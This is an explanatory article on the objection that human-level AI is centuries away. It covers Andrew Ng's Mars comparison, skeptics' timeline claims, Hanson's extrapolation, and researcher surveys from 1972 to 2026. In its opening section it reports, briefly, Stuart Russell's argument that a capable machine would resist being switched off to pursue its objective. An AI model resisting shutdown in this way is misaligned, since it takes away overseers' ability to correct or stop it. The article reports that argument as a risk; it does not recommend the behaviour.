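# The "AGI is centuries away" objection and how skeptics' timelines fared

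## What the objection claims and why it seemed reasonable

The objection from distance is that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is very far off, so work on its dangers can wait. Many scientists and officials made this argument between about 2008 and 2018, while a smaller group of philosophers and computer scientists warned that machines more capable than people might escape human control.

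The best-known version is a comparison with Mars made by Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford University and built AI systems at Google, and who was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He made it in an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which first ran on the news site Fusion. The robotics site Robohub linked to the article on 27 February 2015 (Siegel, 2015). Ng said he saw no path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turned evil. He said he did not work on preventing such a turn for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". If people have settled Mars centuries from now, he said, crowding and pollution might be killing them, and someone might ask how he could fail to care. His answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said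 evil AI might come "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", added "I don't know", and said it was so remote that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

The interviewer then asked whether there would be sentient AI sooner, in 40 years, if progress continued and computers kept getting faster. Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now", without saying whether it would arrive by then. He gave machine translation as his evidence. The English-to-Chinese systems of the day had processed nearly all the parallel text in existence, but translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently.

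Ng kept using the comparison, in shorter forms. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him saying at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng did not mind others forming committees on the subject, as long as he did not have to sit on one. In his Quora answer to *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, also from his time at Baidu, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" and complained that policy makers were already misdirecting resources towards "a phantom". Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017), in *AI's Promise and Risks*, quote a version in which he added, "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". Ng repeated the phrase "hundreds or thousands of years" in a Stanford talk that Lynch (2017) wrote up, and he was still calling fears of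 extinction exaggerated in October 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

Ng gave different accounts of what was centuries away. It was AI that turns evil in the 2015 interview, sentient AI in the 2017 talk, and general intelligence in an undated interview, Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers*. Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, recalls another 2015 wording that begins with "a big difference between intelligence and sentience". That difference is real, but it supports Ng's case less than he seems to have thought, because the main warnings about AI did not depend on sentience. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a capable machine would resist being switched off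 simply because it cannot reach its objective while it is off.

Ng's remark spread widely because of his standing in the field. The interviewer contrasted him with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, outsiders to the technology. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* cites the interview as one of several articles that told readers that real experts in the field were not worried.

### Two premises

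Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Human-level AI is very far off.
2. People cannot usefully work on so distant a danger now, or do not yet need to.
3. So work on the dangers of human-level AI can wait.

The objection rests on a distance premise, that AGI is far away, and a waiting premise, that preparing for it can wait. Much of the appeal of the comparison to overpopulation on Mars is that it expresses both premises at once. Nobody has set foot on the planet, and nobody could sensibly plan for its surplus population. But either premise can be true while the other is false.

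Some people accept that AGI may be far off but still want preparations to begin now. In *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Pogue quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who allows that the systems people fear might be 20, 50 or 100 years away but wants people to think about them now. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* puts the probability of human-level AI within some 300 years at about 75%, barring major disasters. That leaves a one in four chance that it takes longer or never comes, and the essay's writer is still worried about it. Russell makes a similar point in his reply to Ng, arguing that when to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the AI arrives.

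Someone can reject the distance premise and still hold that safety research is premature. They may expect human-level AI in fifteen years but think that nobody can yet tell what sort of machine it will be, so anything researchers built today would suit the wrong one. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread about the interview ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), one commenter separated the question of how imminent the technology is from Ng's complaint that he could see no fruitful problem to work on. Settling the date would not answer that complaint.

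The waiting premise can mean either that useful work cannot be done yet or that it need not be done yet. In his 2015 interview, Ng made the first claim, which depends on the state of knowledge in 2015 and stops being true once someone finds a useful problem to work on, no matter when human-level AI arrives. The "plenty of time" version makes the second claim, which requires estimates of both when human-level AI will arrive and how long preparation will take. Ng gave a very loose figure for the arrival date and none for the preparation time.

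Claiming that human-level AI is far off is different from claiming that it is impossible. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, observed that most people believe computers will never really think, "Not now or ever". Ng, by contrast, told an interviewer in 2015 that even creativity would probably come within reach of computers some day, perhaps after hundreds of years. Someone who thinks human-level AI is merely distant accepts that the problem may arrive, and so must explain why preparation can wait. The waiting premise is unnecessary if human-level AI is impossible, because then there is nothing to prepare for. Speakers have sometimes made both claims at once. Russell quotes a report from the AI100 organisation whose panel wrote that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible".

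### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, though people dispute where the threshold lies. Human-level AI is an older and looser name for the same idea. IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) describes it as machines that rival people "across the board", and its title reflects how widely opinions differed. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In ordinary talk, people often don't distinguish between these terms. Russell, in an interview with the World Economic Forum, listed human-level AI, superintelligent AI and AGI as names for the same goal.

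A timeline is a person's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treated such forecasts as mainly about what machines can do, not how they do it. Ideally, a timeline spreads probabilities over years, and its median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival. Suppose that in 2015 someone gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2080 and 90% by 2300. Their median date is 2080, so they could honestly say that human-level AI was probably many decades away while still giving it a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. A statement like "hundreds of years, maybe thousands, I don't know" gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how likely Ng thought an early arrival was.

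### The record behind the doubt

A skeptic in 2010 could point to half a century of promises that had not come true. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell and published the next year, Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, made four forecasts for the next ten years (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He said a computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or qualitative statements. Without giving a date, he added that the problems machines could handle would "in a visible future" cover the whole range of the human mind. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In emails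 about the source of the forecast, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998).

In a second study, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such forecasts to their original texts. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961, aged 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he predicted more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect around 1994, plus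 or minus ten years.

Some of the most quotable early predictions are misleading out of context or disputed. Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of "any work that a man can do" comes from a passage about comparative advantage, in which he expected people to keep many jobs, including manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article, quotes Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which misspells its robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Others at the time were much more careful. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, told a reporter in 1977 that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years". In a 1972 survey of 67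 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The early field was therefore less uniformly overoptimistic than its reputation suggests, but several of its leaders had published predictions that were wrong by decades.

After these disappointments, the field went through AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific text, and the US government cancelled its support for that work. In 1973 James Lighthill's review for the British research council was so bleak that the British government ended AI funding at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI spending at about the same time. A second boom came in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that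 apply hand-written rules in one narrow specialty. One of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed in 1987, and most of the firms that made them had failed by the early 1990s.

Historians disagree about how severe the AI winters were. Thomas Haigh points out that membership of the field's main professional group nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to 3,500. In Muehlhauser's reading, the boom of the 1980s was mostly about commercially useful programs, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. But the setbacks did change researchers' habits. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts spoke of human-level AI as even a medium-term possibility. People who entered the field in later decades learned from older colleagues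 that promising it would make them look foolish.

Existing AI systems gave skeptics little reason to change their minds. Some early researchers had believed that building a successful chess program would mean finding the core of human thought, but the computer that eventually won at chess could only play chess. When Ng wrote his Quora answer, almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled by hand, and each new task needed its own labelled data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that no program could understand a single page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He also noted that biologists had had the full wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, but the attempt to simulate the worm was still unfinished.

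All this was good evidence against predictions of human-level AI within a decade, but much weaker evidence that it was centuries away. A crude calculation treats each of the 54 years from the field's founding workshop in 1956 to 2010 as a failed trial, and assumes nothing else about the chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, then puts the probability of failing for another *m* years at 55/(55 + *m*). That gives a median date of 2065, a 27% chance of success by 2030, and only about a 15% chance that the wait exceeds 300 years. Nobody should set a timeline this way, since the formula ignores everything known about computers. But skeptics needed some reason beyond past failure to conclude "hundreds of years", and the usual one was that essential ideas were missing. Ng believed this, probably rightly, in 2015. He also wrote on Quora about the breakthrough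 he and his colleagues hoped for: "none of us can predict when there will be one". If the breakthrough was that unpredictable, the missing ideas were a reason for a very wide timeline, with some probability on early dates.

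## What skeptics said about the date of human-level AI, 2008 to 2018

Many skeptical statements from these years were replies to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2029 and argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a "singularity" would follow by about 2045. The word usually means the point at which machines smarter than people start designing still smarter ones, setting off runaway progress. So the skeptics were often addressing runaway superintelligence or Kurzweil's dates rather than human-level AI as such. Someone who rejected his 2045 date might still have expected human-level AI in 2060.

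The best-known statements come from a few sources. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum collected short answers from scientists and executives for *The Singularity* (2008), and in 2017 it asked a new panel when computers would be as capable as the brain. Scott Aaronson responded to Kurzweil's book as a theoretical computer scientist in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves also responded to the book in a 2011 MIT Technology Review article, which is excerpted in the bibliography *Existential risk from AI*. The economist Robin Hanson tried to calculate a date in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012). The linguist Noam Chomsky gave his opinion in a Singularity Weblog interview, *Noam Chomsky the Singularity Is Science Fiction*. The writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs in *Architects of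 Intelligence* (2018).

| Kind of claim | Speaker and date | Claim | Stated confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | Scott Aaronson, 2008 | Human-level AI is "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" | A guess he would make only "at gunpoint" | Aaronson |
| Centuries | Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist, 2008 | No singularity "in the next couple of centuries" | "I doubt it"; it "might happen someday" | IEEE Spectrum |
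| Centuries | Robin Hanson, 2012 | At least a century, "maybe a great many centuries" | "Probably", at current rates of progress | Hanson |
| Centuries | Rodney Brooks, 2017 | "Well over 100 years", maybe "many hundred years" | Firm on the first figure, "maybe" on the second | IEEE Spectrum |
| Centuries | Rodney Brooks, 2018 | 2200 | 50% by that year | Ford |
| Centuries or more | Noam Chomsky, 2011 or later | "Eons away" from a theory of being smart | No hedge | Singularity Weblog |
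| Decades | Gary Marcus, psychologist, 2017 | 20 to 50 years | "Could still be" | IEEE Spectrum |
| Decades | Yann LeCun, deep-learning pioneer, 2018 | 50 years or 100 years | "Not too sure" | Ford |
| Decades | Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneer, 2018 | 10 to 100 years | "A reasonable amount of probability" | Ford |
| Never | Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing, 2008 | A runaway singularity "will never happen" | No hedge | IEEE Spectrum |
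| No date | Steven Pinker, psychologist, 2008 | "Not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity" | No hedge | IEEE Spectrum |
| No date | Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel, 2008 | Unlikely, "at least for a long time" | "I don't know why I feel that way" | IEEE Spectrum |
| No date | Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, 2011 | Not near; "a very long time coming" | "We think" | *Existential risk from AI* |
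| Unknowable | Rodney Brooks, 2008 | Not before 2030; the key abilities "may take 10 years, or it may take 100" | "Strongly suspect", for 2030 only | IEEE Spectrum |

Only one entry includes both a probability and a year, and Brooks gave it because Ford asked for one. Several others give a range or a lower limit, and the rest give no number.

Nobody in the table said that human-level AI would never come. Hawkins's "never" was about an intelligence explosion, which he thought limited resources would prevent. In the same answer, he told IEEE Spectrum that people would build machines more intelligent than humans and that "this might happen quickly". Moore, of Moore's law, doubted that machines would match human hands and bodies, even if engineers made them "intellectually more capable than humans". Pinker listed predictions from his childhood that never came true, such as domed cities and nuclear-powered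 cars, and added that processing power is not "pixie dust". These are fair points against Kurzweil's habit of extending hardware trends, but they don't imply any particular date.

### Aaronson's guess and Yudkowsky's reply

Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the singularity. The first, which he called the most important, came from theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem with perfect clarity and still have no idea how to solve it. That experience had taught him to look for an easier question that researchers would have to answer first, and to hedge when people asked how long the original problem would take. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but before that even the best of them could not "say anything terribly useful about the distance to the top".

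His second reason was that the more remote a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. Another came from programming a robot football team at Cornell, which taught him far more about making robots pass a ball than about intelligence. He thought AI was making plenty of exciting progress but still had far to go, and he rejected the idea that a field must either be failing or be on course to finish within our lifetimes. His other two reasons were that a few smart people were already covering the subject, so others had less need to, and that civilisation might well destroy itself before human-level AI arrived.

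The first reason undermines the guess, because if nobody can see how far off the summit is, nobody can see that it is centuries away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about the dangers of advanced AI, made this objection in the fourth comment under the post. He agreed that Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, because the timing depended on research breakthroughs. But he said this meant Aaronson could predict the timing only very poorly, in either direction, and did not give him "positive knowledge that AI is a long way off". Yudkowsky argued that AI feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to build it, and that people mistake this feeling for information about the date. He contrasted this with making a star out of hydrogen, where physicists understand the requirements well enough to be fairly sure that there is no clever shortcut. His historical examples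 were aircraft and atomic energy, which "still looked fifty years off or impossible" when they were five years off.

Yudkowsky was right about the inference, but his point doesn't show that AI is close, and he said himself that "we may have as much time as you think". His examples are also selected, since both technologies arrived. A fair test would include technologies that looked fifty years off and then took two hundred. The two men disagreed less than the quotation suggests, since Aaronson offered his figure reluctantly and allowed for "black swans along the way". Still, Aaronson leaned heavily towards a long wait, and at the end of the post he was unconvinced that the singularity was near, even if "near" meant before 2300.

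Another commenter, Michael Vassar, objected that he could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia. That fits Aaronson's second reason, that people tend to drop or redefine remote goals, but it makes it strange to predict that people will work steadily for millennia and then reach human-level AI.

### The complexity brake

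Allen and Greaves gave a more detailed argument. The research group AI Impacts sets it out step by step in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software:

1. understand the human brain in scientific detail;
2. duplicate a brain without fully understanding it;
3. create something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

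Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045, so they concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by then.

They argued that the first route would be slowed by what they called the complexity brake, because each advance in brain science uncovers further complexity and makes the next advance harder. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". If so, scanners and computers can improve exponentially while understanding does not. They added that discoveries in neuroscience come irregularly, and that meeting Kurzweil's date would take "a massive acceleration", which they saw no evidence of.

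The second route drew a quick reply from Lincoln Cannon (2011), whose *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* argued that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so engineers could copy a brain without a theory of cognition. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this objection. In a passage excerpted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared the problem to simulating a bird in flight and said that a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Cannon was right that copying a brain requires less understanding than explaining one, but it still requires knowing how each component behaves, and the unfinished simulation of the 302-neuron worm suggests that this is hard even for a tiny nervous system.

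Their argument against the third route was the weakest. They said that AI research appeared far from its goal, was not improving exponentially, and was also subject to the complexity brake. The brake is plausible for brain science, because neuroscientists have to explain the brain that evolution produced. Engineers building a mind from scratch face it only if they must understand every part of what they build. In machine learning they don't, because they write a training procedure that sets the connections. This was already possible in 2011. The next year, a team of Hinton's students won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network that made almost half as many errors as the best existing systems, as Hinton told Ford.

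AI Impacts raises a more general problem, which is that Allen and Greaves called progress slow and the remaining distance long but measured neither. Without comparable measures of both, a reader can't tell whether slow progress would miss 2045 by ten years or five hundred.

Chomsky demanded understanding in a stronger sense. He told Singularity Weblog that a program is a theory written in an odd notation, and that people should ask of it what they ask of any theory: "Does it give insight and understanding?" By that standard he dismissed Deep Blue and IBM's later quiz-show winner, Watson, as little more than publicity. He said that a theory of being smart was "eons away." That claim would still hold if engineers built a machine that could do every intellectual task a person can do but whose workings explained nothing about intelligence, so it is a poor guide to his AGI timeline.

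### Hanson's extrapolation

Robin Hanson was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 2012 he went back to a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, his old specialty. He guessed that over the previous twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from where it started to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. He asked a few others there with twenty years in the field, and they roughly agreed.

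The rest is division. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole journey takes 20/*f* years:

- at 10%, 20/0.10 = 200 years;
- at 5%, 20/0.05 = 400 years.

Twenty of those 200 to 400 years had already passed by 2012, which leaves 180 to 380 and puts human-level ability between about 2192 and 2392. Hanson himself gave a looser estimate of "at least a century" and perhaps many. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum it would take two to four centuries, unless somebody emulated a brain on a computer first, in which case he expected machines as capable as the brain "within a century or so". Quoting the longer estimate without this condition makes him sound more skeptical than he was.

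Hanson went on collecting answers until 2017, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page the group later updated, lists them. Melanie Mitchell said that work on reasoning by analogy had covered 5% of the distance to human level, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation. Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, which implies only another 80 years. Thore Husfeldt said less than 0.5% for work on explanations people can understand, which implies almost 4,000 more years. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level twenty years earlier.

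Getting one date from such a spread requires deciding how many subfields must reach human level before AI as a whole counts as human-level. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* uses the median subfield, which puts human-level AI 372 years from 2020 based on Hanson's answers. It also notes that a few subfields might be enough for AGI, or that some necessary ones might not exist yet.

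The assumption of a steady pace is more doubtful. Most of Hanson's earlier respondents had seen no acceleration, and a few had seen progress slow down. But between July 2015 and July 2016 he added answers from three people who commented on the pace, and all three reported acceleration within the previous five years: David Kelley in data analysis, Henry Kautz in language and Jeff Legault in robotics.

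A straight line can also mislead badly when what drives the progress grows exponentially. Suppose someone invests £1,000 at 10% a year and wants £1 million. After 48 years they have about £100,000, a tenth of the target. If they extrapolated as Hanson did, they would expect to wait another 435 years, but the money arrives in 24. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the two decades Hanson's first respondents were looking back on. If that growth produced their 5%, continuing the trend for 372 years would multiply computing power by about 10<sup>56</sup>, which is physically absurd. The straight line would still be reasonable if new ideas, rather than computing power, were the bottleneck and they came at a constant rate. Hanson's only evidence that they did was the impressions of the people he asked.

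The method also gives very different dates depending on who answers. AI Impacts applied it to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and got 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure. Experience seems to explain part of the gap, since Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield. Answers from the eight such people in the 2016 survey implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. The more experienced researchers may have judged progress more harshly because they remembered further back, or most of the progress may have come recently, so that averaging over twenty years gave a lower rate. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress was accelerating, which favours the second explanation.

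Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that experts who gave a date directly tended to say human-level AI was thirty or forty years away, while those who estimated past progress implied it was centuries away. One possibility she raised was that Hanson's small sample happened to draw on slow subfields or on researchers who were hard to impress. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still put AI at least a century away and thought it was too far off for building up an AI safety field to be useful yet.

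### Decades, and the Ford interviews

Ford's book comes closest in this record to a fair comparison because he asked everyone the same question in interviews between February and August 2018. He wanted the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. Five of the 23 interviewees declined to guess, and many pointed out that an unknown number of hurdles remained. Of the 18 who answered, only Kurzweil (2029) and Brooks (2200) let Ford print their names beside their dates.

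Kurzweil and Brooks also gave the earliest and latest dates. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and said that machines would be only as smart as a mouse by then. Of the other 16 guesses, three fell between 2036 and 2040, ten between 2068 and 2118, and three between 2168 and 2188. Ford gives the mean as 2099, and the median of his list is 2093. Fourteen of the 18 put the even-odds date within a century, and nobody put it more than 182 years away. Ng, one of the 23, had spoken of "hundreds or thousands of years", but no guess on the list is close to a thousand years away. He may have been among the five who gave no date.

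In his interview with Ford, Hinton rejected the idea of a single all-purpose machine. He expected neural networks to overtake people at many things long before they could match human reasoning. When Ford asked about a machine holding a two-hour conversation as well as a human, Hinton gave it "a reasonable amount of probability" of happening in 10 to 100 years, but "a very small probability" before the end of the next decade. His range began in 2028, but he put little weight on its first years.

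LeCun, whose timeline for AGI began at fifty years, thought that machines first had to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. That breakthrough might come in two years and need another ten to work properly, or it might take 10 or 20. He called it "the first mountain" and said that nobody knew how many stood behind it, but he had no doubt that AGI was achievable, or even inevitable. When Ford raised the dangers, LeCun relied on the waiting premise, comparing worry about them to worry about brakes and seat belts before anyone has invented the engine. He did not say that the dangers were a century away.

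Brooks, by contrast, lengthened his estimate. In 2008 he said the basic abilities an AGI would need might take 10 years or 100. By 2017 he was predicting "well over 100" years for machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as people. He had also spoken of recognisably human cognition and consciousness in 2008, so a change of target does not obviously explain the longer estimate. The new estimate followed five years of rapid progress in deep learning, which he evidently did not regard as progress towards that goal.

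Collections of quotations make skeptics look more extreme than they were as a group. Of the 13 people in the table, five spoke of centuries or more, while four of the 18 people who gave Ford a date put it more than a century away. Editors and bloggers probably repeat vivid remarks like "eons away" more often than hedged ones like "I'm not too sure". In his 2012 column *In the Year 9595*, Michael Shermer joked that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be", which gives no date that anyone could check. Even Hanson's percentages came from what Muehlhauser describes as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask".

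The quotations show what respected scientists said and the reasons they gave, but not how many researchers agreed. Ford's list is only a little better as a measure of agreement, because he chose his interviewees for their prominence. He warned that his average was "quite pessimistic" compared with most other surveys, many of them much larger, which had put the date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050.

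## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are the best evidence on whether AI researchers as a whole thought human-level AI was centuries away, and most give a median date 25 to 50 years after the survey. Two results come closer to the "centuries away" view. One is a vote at a 2006 conference, and the other is from the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers gave much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

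### Polls before 2016

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, ran the 1972 poll of computer scientists mentioned earlier. According to archival research in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell 2023), Michie first used the questionnaire that June at a meeting on Lake Como about the social implications of such research. Respondents chose whether computers with adult human intelligence were 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) gives the results as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably head counts. If so, one person chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50.

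The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that this was longer than the 30 to 40 years in almost every later survey she knew of, which doesn't fit the claim that early researchers always thought success was twenty years off. The options were coarse, though, so someone who expected 35 years had to pick 20 or 50.

Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. The waiting premise was already in use. Powell quotes John McCarthy, who attended the Como meeting, as saying it was "too early to speculate".

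The most skeptical answers came from a vote at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The audience included every living participant in the 1956 workshop that founded the field, other prominent researchers and graduate students. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 23 said within 50 years, 50 said more than 50 years, and 50 said never.

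This is the best survey evidence that many researchers believed something like the objection's premise that AGI is very far off. But "more than 50 years" could mean 60 years or 600, and "every other aspect" is a very demanding standard. On the same day, the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. Only 14% of the 110 voters said never, and 46% said within 50 years. The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile as one settled view about machine intelligence.

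Müller and Bostrom ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most people's professions no worse than an ordinary person would, and asked for the years by which respondents gave it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They invited 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied (31%):

- at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 43 of 88 people replied, with a median date of 2048;
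- at two conferences on AGI, 72 of 111 replied, with a median of 2040;
- in the Greek AI association, 26 of about 250 replied, with a median of 2050;
- among 100 of the most cited living authors in AI, 29 replied, also with a median of 2050.

The overall median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for even odds, and 2075 for a 90% chance. The mean date for even odds was much later, 2081, because some respondents gave very distant years and the form accepted any year up to 5000. Seven people (4%) said HLMI would never reach even odds. Some respondents thought HLMI was centuries away, but they were a minority in all four groups.

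### The AI Impacts surveys and later panels

AI Impacts began surveying on a larger scale in 2016, when it contacted 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences. Slate Star Codex reports that 352 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe two further rounds, in 2022 and 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All three rounds used almost the same questions. They defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's. The organisers randomly selected other respondents to answer questions about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

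Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Each headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which is not quite the same as the median of everyone's individual dates.

| Survey | Replies | Milestone | Date for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's poll, 1972 | About 63 of 67 | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 |
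| AI@50, 2006 | 123 votes | Every aspect of human intelligence simulated | After 2056 |
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | 352 (22%) | HLMI / FAOL | 2061 / 2136 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI / FAOL | 2060 / 2164 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI / FAOL | 2047 / 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Standing panel of experts | All mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

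The dates moved in both directions. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date became one year earlier, while the FAOL date became 28 years later. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019 and found that their HLMI date had moved from 2062 to 2076, despite several years of rapid progress in deep learning.

In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two gave very similar answers to everyone else, so the change of sample does not explain the shift. Respondents to both surveys also gave dates for 32 specific tasks, and these moved only one year earlier on average. Nearer dates have less room to move, but researchers still seem to have revised their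 distant forecasts much more than their expectations for the next few years.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run another round in 2024 and would publish the results soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

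The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives answers collected in April and May 2026. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

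The 2050 figure assumes that the panel reaches agreement this century, and there is a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the medians gives a rough unconditional forecast of 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' upper quartile was 2065, which gives 60% by then (0.8 × 0.75), so the unconditional forecast reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. The forecast is also for when panelists will agree that AGI has arrived, which may be years after it does. Even with these adjustments, the forecast date is decades away, not centuries.

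### Tasks and occupations

The answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the claim that the field expected human-level AI within decades. A skeptic could fairly cite the 2022 survey, in which researchers put FAOL 142 years away, although the same survey put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2060.

In every round, respondents put HLMI more than sixty years before FAOL, though the two milestones should arrive at almost the same time. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of respondents cannot explain the gap.

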